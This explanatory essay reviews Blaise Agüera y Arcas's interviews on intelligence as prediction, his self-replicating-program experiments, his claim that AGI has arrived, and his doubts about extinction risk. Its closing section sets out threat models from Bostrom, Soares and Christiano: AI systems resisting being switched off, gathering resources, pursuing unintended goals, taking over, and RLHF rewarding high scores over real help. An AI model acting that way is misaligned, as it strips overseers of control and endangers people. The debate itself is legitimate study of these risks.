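# Blaise Agüera y Arcas's interviews on intelligence and AI risk

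## The interviews and his claim that intelligence is prediction

Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president and fellow at Google and the founder of its Paradigms of Intelligence group, which does basic research on AI, neuroscience and artificial life. He earned a physics degree at Princeton, moved into neuroscience, and then founded a start-up that Microsoft bought. He left Microsoft in 2014 for Google, where he invented federated learning, a way to train a model across many people's devices without collecting their data. His interviews promote three books. *Who Are We Now?* (2023) is about changes in human identity. *What Is Intelligence?* (MIT Press, September 2025) is 600 pages long. According to Penguin Random House, the much shorter *What Is Life?* is also the first part of that book.

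In the interviews, he argues that intelligence is prediction, and much of the rest of what he says depends on this claim. He says that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks and not only the one its makers built it for, has already arrived. He thinks the fear of existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, is misplaced. He also discusses whether AI systems have agency, the capacity to act on the world in pursuit of goals, and whether people owe them moral consideration, which means counting a being's interests for its own sake.

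### The interviews

The series starts with the Carnegie Council podcast *AI, Movable Type, & Federated Learning* (19 January 2022), in which Anja Kaspersen asked Agüera y Arcas about subjects ranging from Gutenberg's printing press to nuclear weapons. The Seattle paper The Stranger interviewed him in 2023. In August 2024 he talked to the physicist Sean Carroll on the Mindscape podcast. That episode, *Blaise Agüera y Arcas on the Emergence of Replication and Computation*, remains the fullest account of his origin-of-life experiments, which were then less than a year old. Cashin-Garbutt (2025) interviewed him for the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, after he lectured there. The interview is titled *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*

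The long book led to several talks and interviews. He gave a talk in San Francisco on 16 September 2025, which the Long Now Foundation published as *What is Intelligence?* (2025), and answered Closer To Truth's *Five Questions with Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2025) in October. That December, the Los Angeles Review of Books ran Crockett (2025), *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, which covers topics including free will and alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behavior match what people intend or value. He spoke with MIT's Poggio Lab in early 2026 and with the online magazine 3 Quarks Daily in December 2026.

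His definition of intelligence changed during these years. In 2022, following Alan Turing, he told Kaspersen that intelligence is the gap between an observer's ability to understand something and what the thing actually does. By his 2024 Sainsbury lecture, he was defining it as a capacity of the system itself, "the ability to model, predict, and influence one's future". The two definitions are hard to reconcile, because a predictor that somebody fully understood would count as intelligent under the later one but not the earlier one. By the time he spoke to Crockett, he was applying Turing's remark to agency instead of intelligence.

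### From phone keyboards to LaMDA

Agüera y Arcas's team built next-word prediction for Gboard, the Android phone keyboard. In 2015 neither he nor anyone he knew expected this work to produce general intelligence. In the Long Now talk, he said he had thought of it as narrow AI and assumed that neuroscience would one day reveal what was missing. Colleagues thought the missing ingredient, which he called "pixie dust" when speaking to the Poggio Lab, might be special structures for handling meaning or built-in frames for organising knowledge.

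Google then built much larger versions of the same kind of predictor, first a chatbot named Meena and then, in 2021, its successor, LaMDA. Both were early large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind today's chatbots and agents. LLMs learn from vast amounts of text through next-token prediction, which means guessing the next word or word fragment from those before it. Agüera y Arcas stayed up late talking to LaMDA. It could write a short working function that did not appear in its training data, explain why a joke was funny, and apply a term he had just defined. It did these things badly by later standards, but he concluded that further improvement was a matter of scale and tweaking. Whether LaMDA was also sentient is a separate dispute.

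Agüera y Arcas says there is no magic in the transformer, the network design behind LaMDA. It suits massively parallel training, and he thinks other designs would do much the same but use the hardware less efficiently. He concluded from this that the predictive brain hypothesis must be right. This is the view in neuroscience that brains evolved to predict the future, including the results of their own actions, and he traces it back at least to Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century. On this view, a brain estimates P(future | past), the probability of each possible future given what has happened so far. It makes that estimate for each action open to it and picks the action with the best predicted future.

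He told Crockett that the success of LLMs is "a very powerful vindication" of the hypothesis. That seems too strong, because the hypothesis is about what brains do and why they evolved, and a machine that runs on text isn't enough to settle either question. But LaMDA did remove the objection, which he had shared, that prediction is too limited a task to produce jokes or working code.

Agüera y Arcas compares insect wings with bird wings, which both serve for flight but are made of completely different materials. He uses the comparison to support functionalism, the view that what a system does, whatever its material, makes it alive or intelligent or a mind. A kidney has a function, so breaking it in half leaves you without a working kidney, whereas breaking a rock in half just gives you two rocks. An artificial kidney that filtered urea would do as well, even if it were made of carbon nanotubes.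 A functionalist can therefore call an LLM intelligent despite the differences between neurons and chips. But if different mechanisms can serve the same function, any inference from how LLMs work to how brains work is weaker, just as an insect wing is a poor guide to a bird's anatomy. Agüera y Arcas grants that nobody yet knows the brain's learning rule.

### Why prediction might amount to understanding

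Many critics answer that LLMs are "just" statistics. Ted Chiang, a science-fiction writer and friend of Agüera y Arcas, made this objection in a New Yorker article that called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, meaning a compressed copy that has lost detail. Agüera y Arcas accepts the description but rejects the implication that a compressed copy cannot be intelligent, because he thinks compression forces understanding.

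The link between prediction and compression is standard information theory. If a predictor gives the next word probability p, an ideal code can store that word in −log₂ p bits. A word with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Better predictions make a shorter file, so a model that learns to predict text is also learning to compress it.

A very short file has to contain a method for working out answers, because a list of the answers would be too long. His example is the multiplication table. A learner with room for a hundred facts can memorise every product of two single digits. But the 900 three-digit numbers form 810,000 ordered pairs, or about 405,000 if the learner notices that order makes no difference. Memorising all those products is impractical for a person and wasteful for a machine. The schoolbook method works them out from the original hundred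 facts and some rules for shifting and carrying. For example, 347 × 286 is the sum of 347 × 6 (2,082), 347 × 80 (27,760) and 347 × 200 (69,400), which is 99,242. That takes nine single-digit products and some addition. The same method handles the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers with no new facts, whereas a learner who relied on memorising would have to start again.

So a learner that has to reproduce more products than it can store does best to find the algorithm, which also lets it answer questions it has never seen. This is roughly what Agüera y Arcas means by understanding, and he judges it by how well a model generalises outside its original domain.

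Multiplication is a favourable example, though, because it has a short exact rule, and most of what people write about does not. Where there is no such rule, or where training stops before the model finds it, rules of thumb can predict quite well. John Gabrieli Buchet, who interviewed him for the Poggio Lab, pressed him on whether an LLM has a loose collection of local heuristics or a simulator that could work out what would happen if something knocked Saturn out of its orbit. Agüera y Arcas replied that the real question is how well the model generalises, which a lookup table does poorly and a simulation does well. He acknowledged that a model trained only on text will grasp three-dimensional space less well than one also trained on video. He also calls LLMs jagged, meaning very good at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder.

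This is a reasonable answer, but accepting it means conceding that compression pushes a model towards understanding without guaranteeing it. Researchers would have to test how much a particular model understands subject by subject.

Carroll raised a related doubt on Mindscape, saying that LLMs imitate the output of human thought and that their failures on simple questions suggest they do not think as people do. Agüera y Arcas agreed that their strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's. He added that nobody has measured how a person would do under the same conditions, and that he could only imagine how many silly answers he would give if someone copied him a billion times and demanded instant replies.

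### From prediction to life

If intelligence is the modelling of one's surroundings, bacteria that swim towards sugar have some, so it need not have started with brains. Agüera y Arcas therefore goes back to the origin of life. He begins with John von Neumann, who asked around 1950 how a machine could build another as complex as itself. Von Neumann's design has a machine that builds whatever a tape of instructions specifies and a second machine that copies the tape, which includes the plans for both machines. Living cells turned out to work this way, with DNA as the tape, the ribosome as the builder and an enzyme, DNA polymerase, as the copier. The builder in von Neumann's design is a universal computer, which can run any program, and Agüera y Arcas concludes that nothing can live without computing.

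He and his colleagues ran an experiment named BFF to find out whether self-copying programs could arise from noise. The name comes from Brainfuck, a programming language with eight instructions. The experiment starts with a "soup" of tapes, each holding 64 random bytes. The computer draws two tapes, joins them end to end and runs the 128 bytes as a single program that can rewrite itself. Then it separates the halves, returns them to the soup and repeats the process. It doesn't score the tapes or favour one over another. In his first version, only seven of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, so a joined pair held three or four instructions on average and most runs changed nothing.

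After a few million interactions, the soup changes abruptly. In the runs he showed at Long Now, which used 8,192 tapes, the number of operations per interaction rose from about two to several thousand. There were about 5,000 copies of one program, and the soup could be compressed to about 5% of its original size.

In *Computational Life* (2024), which he wrote with seven co-authors, the soups usually held 131,072 programs, and self-copiers took over in 40% of runs within 16,000 epochs. If an epoch is one round in which every program pairs off once, that is about a billion interactions, and self-copiers had still not taken over in the other 60% of runs. The "few million" interactions he mentions in the interviews fit much smaller soups.

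Takeovers happened at least as often with random mutation switched off. This astonished him, and he came to think that symbiogenesis, the merging of separate living things into a larger one, is a greater source of novelty in evolution than mutation. He also draws on this idea to explain why he does not fear AI. The biologist Lynn Margulis had shown that mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria. He told Carroll that in BFF, single instructions copy one another, combine into fragments, and eventually fuse into a tape that copies itself whole.

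He has since co-authored a paper that undercuts this reading. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector in *BFF* that recognises a self-copier when it first appears, before it has spread. The detector runs a candidate program against random partners for five generations and checks that the copies still work. This let them measure how many programs each method has to go through before it finds a self-copier.

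| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| BFF interactions | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions BFF writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Blind sampling beats BFF when the odds of each byte value are chosen sensibly. The best choice of odds still won when Knierim and colleagues let programs change gradually, with each byte having a 1-in-200 chance of mutating per step. It needed 1.9 million programs, whereas gradual mutation with all values equally likely needed hundreds of millions. They also cancelled any interaction that merged fragments beyond a set level of complexity. Self-copiers still appeared but did not take over, so merging helps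 a copier spread, but copiers can appear in BFF without it.

Agüera y Arcas had conceded part of this to the Poggio Lab some months earlier, saying that the complexity in BFF is no greater than random selection can produce. But in the same conversation he said that life does not look as if random mutations drive it at all. Evidence for that claim will have to come from biology. Knierim and colleagues still believe that recombination is powerful in living things, but they do not think BFF's interactions model it effectively.

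His broadest conclusion, which he called tentative at Long Now, was that pretty much any universe with randomness and room for computation will evolve life. But *Computational Life* reported that no self-copiers emerged in SUBLEQ, a one-instruction language that can compute anything. He told Carroll that in such cases self-copiers probably just take too long to appear. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) proved that waiting will not always help, because the ability to compute is not enough by itself. They constructed a one-dimensional grid world in which small moving heads can carry out any computation, but a head halts as soon as it meets another or enters a cell that another has marked. Because the heads can never pass anything on, no active pattern can multiply without limit. The world is contrived, and Cotler and colleagues note that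 most natural examples of such grids do better.

It may not be necessary either, at least in the strong form he takes from von Neumann. Cotler and colleagues point to Langton's loops, simple patterns that copy themselves but cannot run arbitrary programs. Agüera y Arcas could answer that his claim covers only life that keeps evolving, not everything that copies itself.

BFF is relevant to chemistry because it shows that copying can start from disorder in a system nobody designed to copy, but it doesn't show how likely that was on the early Earth. Agüera y Arcas says himself that the time copying takes to appear depends heavily on the instruction set, and nobody knows which instruction set corresponds to a warm ocean vent. When Carroll asked where the energy was, Agüera y Arcas conceded that BFF conserves nothing. He argued that computing in the physical world uses energy, which is why real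 replicators need a metabolism. He may well be right, but his argument doesn't come from the experiment.

BFF's programs copy themselves, but nothing in the soup requires them to predict, so BFF doesn't bear on brains either. Agüera y Arcas connects copying to prediction with a separate argument. He told Cashin-Garbutt that a thing that copies itself in a changing world, alongside others like it, will do better if it can anticipate what the others do. This is ordinary natural selection, and it would be just as plausible if nobody had run BFF.

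### Poggio's question

Agüera y Arcas credits the principle behind the experiment to the chemist Addy Pross, who named it dynamic kinetic stability. A fragile thing that copies itself can last indefinitely, whereas a lump of granite can only wear away, however slowly. Agüera y Arcas treats this principle as a kind of second law for living matter, a counterweight to the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder grows.

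Tomaso Poggio, whose MIT lab hosted the 2026 conversation, had Buchet ask whether this law has a mathematical formulation or a proof. It does not have one yet. Agüera y Arcas said he had some unpublished theory, but it had trouble with BFF in particular and was "still a work in progress". He wants to combine population dynamics with the Smoluchowski coagulation equations, which physicists use for particles that clump. The equations describe how quickly smaller clumps join to form clumps of a given size, and how quickly those clumps merge into bigger ones. For some rates of joining, a giant clump forms suddenly, much as a self-copier takes over a soup.

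In 2024 he told Carroll that one could write a theorem that life will arise wherever there is computation, noise and interaction. By 2026 he was comparing himself to Sadi Carnot, who analysed heat engines decades before Ludwig Boltzmann explained heat statistically. Another difficulty is that his equations describe merging, which BFF turned out not to need for its first self-copier. A theory based on them might explain how self-copiers took over without explaining how the first one arose.

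### The correction of December 2026

In a December 2026 interview with 3 Quarks Daily, Agüera y Arcas revised his claim that intelligence is prediction. He said he had overemphasized prediction, which matters only when it changes what one does. Earlier that year, he had already asked the Poggio Lab what the point of a brain would be if it could not act to change its future, and the definition in his 2024 lecture included influencing the future as well as predicting it.

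But the revision changes what LaMDA can be evidence for. A network that only assigned probabilities to finished text might predict superbly, but on the revised view that would be weak evidence of intelligence. A chatbot differs because, as he pointed out to Crockett, it outputs its predictions and must then base further predictions on them. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs or actions that score well, ties prediction to action more closely than imitating text does. If he holds to the correction, his case for machine intelligence has to rest less on next-token prediction and more on what agents do with it. The surprise of 2021 would then be evidence about how a machine can acquire a model of the world, but he would need separate evidence about how the machine uses that model.

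## His case that general AI has already arrived

Well before his correction of December 2026, Agüera y Arcas was saying that AGI had arrived. The correction barely weakens this claim, which rests on the range of things models can do. "We already have AGI," he told Vishal Mathur in the Hindustan Times' *Google’s Blaise Aguera y Arcas* (2025). He had been a little more cautious on Mindscape in 2024, when he told Carroll that current models were intelligent and that he was in a minority in thinking so. In early 2026 he told Buchet at the Poggio Lab that he found it "extremely confusing" when AI researchers denied that the models had general intelligence, since the models were already better than either he or Buchet was at a lot of things.

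Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, made the claim in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an October 2023 essay in the magazine Noema. They wrote that the models of the day had many flaws but that people would one day recognise them as the first true examples of AGI.

### What he means by "general"

Agüera y Arcas says people needed the word "general" only because the meaning of "AI" had narrowed. AI originally meant something that could hold a conversation and do the various things people do. He gave Carroll the examples of folding the laundry and walking the dog. Then people began to use the term for programs that recognised speech, faces or handwriting. Engineers trained each program to do one task, which is all it can do. "AGI" became the name for what people had originally meant by "AI".

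Agüera y Arcas told the Hindustan Times that "we got rid of the narrow" when developers stopped picking tasks for models and instead trained LLMs on whatever people had written. Internet text leaves a lot out, but it covers everything people care enough about to discuss, so a model that learns to continue it has to pick up some law, cookery and arithmetic.

This shows that LLMs aren't narrow, but not that they can do what people do. His own examples include folding laundry, which a chatbot can't do. He needs a further argument that being "trained on everything" makes a model "able to do most things well enough".

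He argued to Crockett that if you took a current model back to the year 2000 and asked anybody on the street whether it was intelligent, they would say yes. He is probably right, but a stranger's first impression is weak evidence of intelligence. In the 1960s people credited understanding to ELIZA, a program that mostly turned their own sentences back into questions. A first impression would also miss the faults he reports, which tend to show up after hours of work with a model.

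He makes a better historical point about the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque introduced in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. Test takers must identify what a pronoun refers to in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where changing "big" to "small" changes the answer. Language models had beaten it by 2019. Agüera y Arcas says AGI arrived around then and that people have been moving the goalposts ever since.

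Moving the goalposts is sometimes reasonable. If a model passes a test of common sense and then fails an easy puzzle, the test may have measured less than its inventor hoped. Agüera y Arcas's complaint is fairer against critics who never say what would satisfy them, but some critics do. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), Miles Brundage and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

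### The debate with Melanie Mitchell

Agüera y Arcas also thinks that critics hold models to a standard that people fail. His favourite example comes from a public debate at Town Hall in Seattle with Melanie Mitchell, an AI scientist and a friend of his. After Mitchell said that LLMs lack common sense, he asked her three or four of the questions that supposedly show this, and she got one wrong. He told Crockett that Mitchell is very smart and that he wouldn't have done any better in a fair test.

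The story is a good reply to anyone who treats a single wrong answer as proof that an AI has no model of the world. As he told Buchet, nobody concludes that about people from one person's slip, and what matters is how often a person or an AI goes wrong across many such problems. But we can excuse Mitchell's muddled puzzle because she also crosses roads, keeps appointments and notices when a friend is upset, all of which is evidence that she understands the world. How much evidence of this kind exists for a new AI model is in dispute. Mistakes also matter more when millions of people rely on the same model, since its copies tend to make the same ones.

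When Carroll brought up the simple questions that LLMs got wrong, Agüera y Arcas replied in part that this was "very much a moving target". He made the same point to Crockett in December 2025, saying that people who said LLMs couldn't solve river-crossing puzzles might have been right six months earlier but no longer were. He also told Buchet that models now fail 1% of the time on some questions that they got wrong every time a year before. He gave no source for the figure, but models have been improving on such questions.

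He doesn't expect the unevenness to vanish. He calls people jagged too, and compares humans and models to two keys whose teeth don't match. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model of September 2026, fits the comparison. AGI Society gives its scores as 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software. Scores on different tests aren't strictly comparable, but few people who could solve the mathematics problems would struggle with the software tasks.

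### World models, recurrence and memory

Buchet questioned how LLMs reach their answers, as well as whether those answers are right. When he asked whether an LLM has local rules of thumb or a real causal simulator, he was drawing on a scale he credited to Jacob Andreas at MIT. The scale runs from a lookup table through a map and an orrery to a simulator. An orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, can show where a planet will be next year but can't be used to answer Buchet's question about Saturn.

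Agüera y Arcas told Buchet that anybody who denies that LLMs have world models is "just in denial", although Buchet had already granted that they have some kind of world model and asked which kind. More usefully, he conceded that language is an inefficient way to learn about the world. He said that a model that could crawl around like a baby would need much less exposure, and that running experiments helps a learner test its generalisations and throw out the bad ones.

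The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark now provides some direct evidence on this. It places an AI agent in unfamiliar environments without any instructions in words, so the agent has to explore, guess the goal and work out how each environment behaves. Memorised rules of thumb wouldn't help a model much there. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the benchmark's median human baseline on 96% of levels. However, the environments are small and artificial, and ARC Prize cautions that a top score isn't proof of AGI.

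Buchet also asked about recurrence. A recurrent network carries an internal state forward from moment to moment, as brains do. Its state at step t is hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the new input. A transformer has no such state. Agüera y Arcas answered that a chatbot adds each word it produces to its context window, the text it can use as input, so the window does the same job. He is right in principle. Substituting the formula into itself repeatedly shows that hₜ depends only on the starting state and the inputs x₁ to xₜ, and a system with access to its whole history has all of that information. But the chatbot has to go back over that history for every word, which he called "crazy wasteful" when a window can hold about as much text as *The Lord of the Rings*.

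Buchet next argued that having the information is different from learning to use it. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, used mathematical series that could perhaps represent any function, but that didn't establish what a machine could learn with them in practice. Agüera y Arcas agreed about Wiener. Buchet then said the same might be true of transformers, but moved on to world models before getting an answer. Perhaps the best reply is to look at what the models have learned, which now includes very long chains of mathematical reasoning. A recurrent design might still learn things that transformers can't, or learn the same things from far less data.

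Agüera y Arcas concedes the most on memory. He told Buchet that a couple of years earlier, some people had thought a long enough context window might turn into a long-term memory, but it has become clear that it doesn't. A model does worse with too much in its window. If a user tells it to stop doing something or to change direction, the old material stays in the window because the model can't forget. Its first answer to a long, careful prompt is sometimes much better than what it produces after a long series of exchanges.

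A model can learn quickly within a single conversation. Agüera y Arcas told the Hindustan Times about an experiment in which his colleagues gave a model a translation of the New Testament into a language with few written resources, and the model began to converse in that language reasonably well. Its weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts, hadn't changed, so the model loses the skill in the next conversation unless somebody supplies the text again. Agents get around this by keeping files and reading them back in, and he compares them to a person with memory problems who relies on a notebook.

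The notebook can make a big difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning state between requests. This supports his view that engineers can work around the gap, at least over the length of one test. It also means that what a model can do depends a good deal on the software around it.

He told the Hindustan Times that current AI systems can be general even though they lack long-term memory, sometimes make surprising errors and aren't designed like brains. That is correct on his definition. A person who couldn't form new memories could still talk sensibly about many subjects. But you couldn't train that person for a job by correcting their mistakes over a few months, and many people who ask whether AGI is here want to know about jobs.

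### The test of unsolved problems

When Crockett asked which test of AI he found valuable, Agüera y Arcas said that he doesn't think intelligence is a single quantity, but that one meaningful test would be whether LLMs could produce new inventions and proofs. Models from Google and OpenAI had recently done very well on Mathematical Olympiad problems, and he saw signs of originality in some solutions. But people had already solved those problems, so he couldn't be sure that the answers weren't in the training data. He imagined a "golden" test made up entirely of open mathematical statements, which would rule this out. Any score above zero would mean that an AI had done something both correct and creative.

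AI passed this test within a year. The first candidate came in September 2026, when OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model generated the proof and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it, but AGI Society noted that month that the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny. The clear pass came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported the release in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified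 it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach until Claude got far ahead of him near the end, so Claude deserves a substantial share of the credit, though not all of it.

The Riemann proof refutes the objection that LLMs can only recombine what people have already written, if "recombine" means producing nothing new. It gives less support to his claim that AGI had already arrived. He made that claim about models that couldn't have proved such a theorem, and a proof in 2026 can't show that a chatbot of 2023 was general. Mathematics is also a single subject, and an unusually convenient one because a computer can check the answers, so a system might excel at it and still be bad at running a small shop.

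He would probably accept this. The physicist David Deutsch treats the creation of new knowledge as the threshold for intelligence. Agüera y Arcas told Crockett that this threshold is too high because most people wouldn't meet it. If ordinary people can fail the test and still have general intelligence, then general intelligence can't consist of passing it.

### How much of the dispute is about the word

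Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, said in December 2025 that AGI had not arrived. In May 2026, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he predicted that it could arrive in four years or sooner. The predicted date had hardly changed in a year, judging by the headline of Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025). Hassabis and Agüera y Arcas are both senior people at Google and can presumably try the same models, but they disagree about whether AGI is already here.

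Most of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Google (2025) defines it as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, while Agüera y Arcas requires only that a system not be confined to particular tasks. If a model could attempt a thousand kinds of task, each about as well as a weak student, he would call it AGI. It wouldn't meet Google's definition, even if everyone agreed on its test scores.

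Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework rates a system's breadth separately from its performance. In 2023 it classed ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", the lowest grade of general system, and listed the next grade, "competent AGI", as not yet achieved. Agüera y Arcas and Hassabis could both accept that classification.

Agüera y Arcas and Hassabis are also fairly close on the facts. Hassabis said in May 2025 that reaching AGI would take both scaling known techniques as far as possible and working on whatever comes next. Agüera y Arcas says he saw no need for a profound qualitative jump after LaMDA, but he also told Buchet that growing transformers would "definitely" not solve all problems, and that he would love to know how the hippocampus works because AI researchers could learn from it. Calling the present systems AGI doesn't settle the remaining empirical questions, such as whether a model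 can remember a correction for a year, how often it fails at routine work, and whether fixing these things takes new ideas or only more engineering.

Others now use the word just as loosely. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

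Agüera y Arcas is right in his own sense of "AGI", and he was probably right in 2023. But a listener who hears "we already have AGI" is likely to picture something that could take over an office worker's job, and his argument about open text and single tasks doesn't show that such a system exists. The results of 2026 are much stronger evidence for AGI in this more demanding sense than anything he had when he first made the claim.

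### Societies of agents

In March 2026, on Google's podcast episode *The Next Leap for Intelligence*, he repeated that general intelligence was already here. Six months later, the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI from Google DeepMind, carried an essay he co-wrote that seems to put AGI in the future. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) write that AGI "may arrive" through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. The institute's introduction to itself also uses the phrase "As we near AGI".

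Taken literally, "may arrive" and "already here" conflict. The simplest explanation is that the 2026 essay uses "AGI" in the institute's more demanding sense. He had combined similar claims before in *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, a 2025 Noema essay he co-wrote with James Manyika, also of Google. It holds both that AGI may already be here and that intelligence is fundamentally social.

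Another reading fits better with the rest of what he says. He told Carroll that human intelligence is itself collective. The average New Yorker doesn't know how a toilet works, and people credit individuals with abilities that belong to a whole society. If so, "as capable as humans" could mean as capable as one person or as capable as all of us working together. A single model might already count as general by the first standard, while only a large and well-organised group of agents could meet the second. This distinction would let him keep both statements, though as far as his interviews show, he hasn't used it to reconcile them.

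His interest in groups comes from symbiogenesis. Cells joined to make bodies, people joined to make cultures, and he expects AI to grow more capable in the same way. He told Buchet that the key is to look at how models work together as well as scaling single ones. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, reject the idea that a single mind will bootstrap itself to godlike intelligence. They cite findings that advanced models already simulate something like a conversation between several agents while they reason, and that this makes their answers more accurate.

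In practice, organising agents means writing software that divides up a job, passes results along and checks them. According to the September essay, as Neely (2026) reports in *Agent networks*, what looks like a single agent is really a shifting group of models, plus the tools and stored information they use. Bratton and his co-authors think a good arrangement can often beat a single model that is nominally smarter.

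The evidence for this is mixed. Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the surrounding software can matter, but it involved one model with a better memory, not a society of agents. Agüera y Arcas admitted to Buchet that the recent experiments with societies of AI agents had been "problematic in a lot of ways", with people involved in ways nobody had controlled for. He also said that his own team's work biased his answer.

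The proposed Navier–Stokes proof shows why it matters whether one assesses a single model or a group. OpenAI says one of its models generated the proof and another checked it. AGI Society therefore warns against counting all of this work as evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which is sensible if the question is whether a particular model is AGI. On the September essay's view, it would be natural to assess the two models together, along with the people who set them to work.

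## His case against fearing extinction from AI

Agüera y Arcas thinks that general AI is here and that progress shows no sign of stalling, yet he isn't afraid that AI will wipe people out. He gave his fullest explanation in December 2025, when Crockett asked him whether the anxiety about AI was warranted. He had already made the case in "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk", an essay he co-wrote for Noema in 2023.

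He told Crockett that the anxiety is "not baseless" but that people often express it irrationally. Agüera y Arcas expects disruption on the scale of the century from 1870 to 1970. When J. R. R. Tolkien was a child, armies still made cavalry charges, and by the time he died they had the hydrogen bomb. Agüera y Arcas worries about whether our way of doing politics still makes sense, whether the economic system can still work for people, and whether human brains are badly calibrated for social media. But he thinks fear of "runaway malign AI" reveals more about our psychology than about the world, and that nuclear weapons and climate change are the real dangers.

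The comparison with Tolkien's lifetime does little to support his case, because the same burst of progress produced the hydrogen bomb, and he counts nuclear weapons among the things that are truly dangerous. The psychology of a fear also doesn't settle whether it is justified, since people may be born ready to fear snakes and some snakes are venomous.

### Bostrom's alien

He argues mainly against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the risk of extinction from AI widely known. As Agüera y Arcas describes it, Bostrom imagined an alien mind extremely good at adversarial games, "a kind of superintelligent spider" whose thinking nobody could follow. Agüera y Arcas replies that developers got general AI to work by training it on huge amounts of human language. He says the result is very human, "for good and for ill", and even makes humanlike mistakes in logic.

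He had made similar claims for years. In December 2023, The Stranger reported his view that AI is "exactly us". According to Mudede's *Do Not Fear AI*, Agüera y Arcas reasons that because human brains evolved among other human brains, an AI that came close to human intelligence would have to be social too.

He is right that LLMs differ from what many people expected in 2014. If you ask a chatbot how to get rid of the mice in your house, you don't have to tell it not to burn the house down. That makes one old scenario less likely, in which a machine causes a disaster by taking a request too literally.

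But Bostrom's argument applies even if a machine understands people and doesn't like to compete with them. He argued that you can infer little about a system's goals from its intelligence. He also argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because it would achieve less without resources or once switched off. Humans have such reasons too, so an AI's likeness to us would protect us only if it included caring about the right things.

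### Soares and Christiano

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the opposing case in several interviews in 2025. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Greenberg (2025) asked him about the "alien drives" that emerge from training and about AIs that are "grown" and not "crafted". Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a model until its outputs score well. They don't write its goals, so they get whatever drives happen to produce those outputs.

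Soares compares this process to evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors a liking for sweet food and sex because these led to descendants at the time. People now use artificial sweeteners and contraception. We understand that selection favoured leaving descendants, but most of us don't make that our goal. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that a superintelligence would likewise end up with goals its makers never intended and would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Soares told Bateman, who interviewed him for the Carnegie Endowment, that the United States, China and other countries should work together to stop anyone from building one.

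Soares argues that AI could cause human extinction through indifference alone, so he isn't predicting the malign AI that Agüera y Arcas dismisses. LLMs' strong understanding of people doesn't remove this danger, because understanding what somebody wants is different from wanting it too.

Paul Christiano has worked much closer to the systems that Agüera y Arcas describes. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. On 9 November 2026, he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective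 as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, and he said that human self-determination would be over even if they didn't.

Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" within three years if development continues as fast as possible. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year alone was more like 10% than 1%. These figures are one expert's judgement, and nobody has a tested way of calculating them, so his reasons matter more. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, called RLHF a temporary band-aid because it rewards an AI for getting high scores and doesn't teach it to genuinely help people. Patel's summary of the interview adds that Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations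 of models. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

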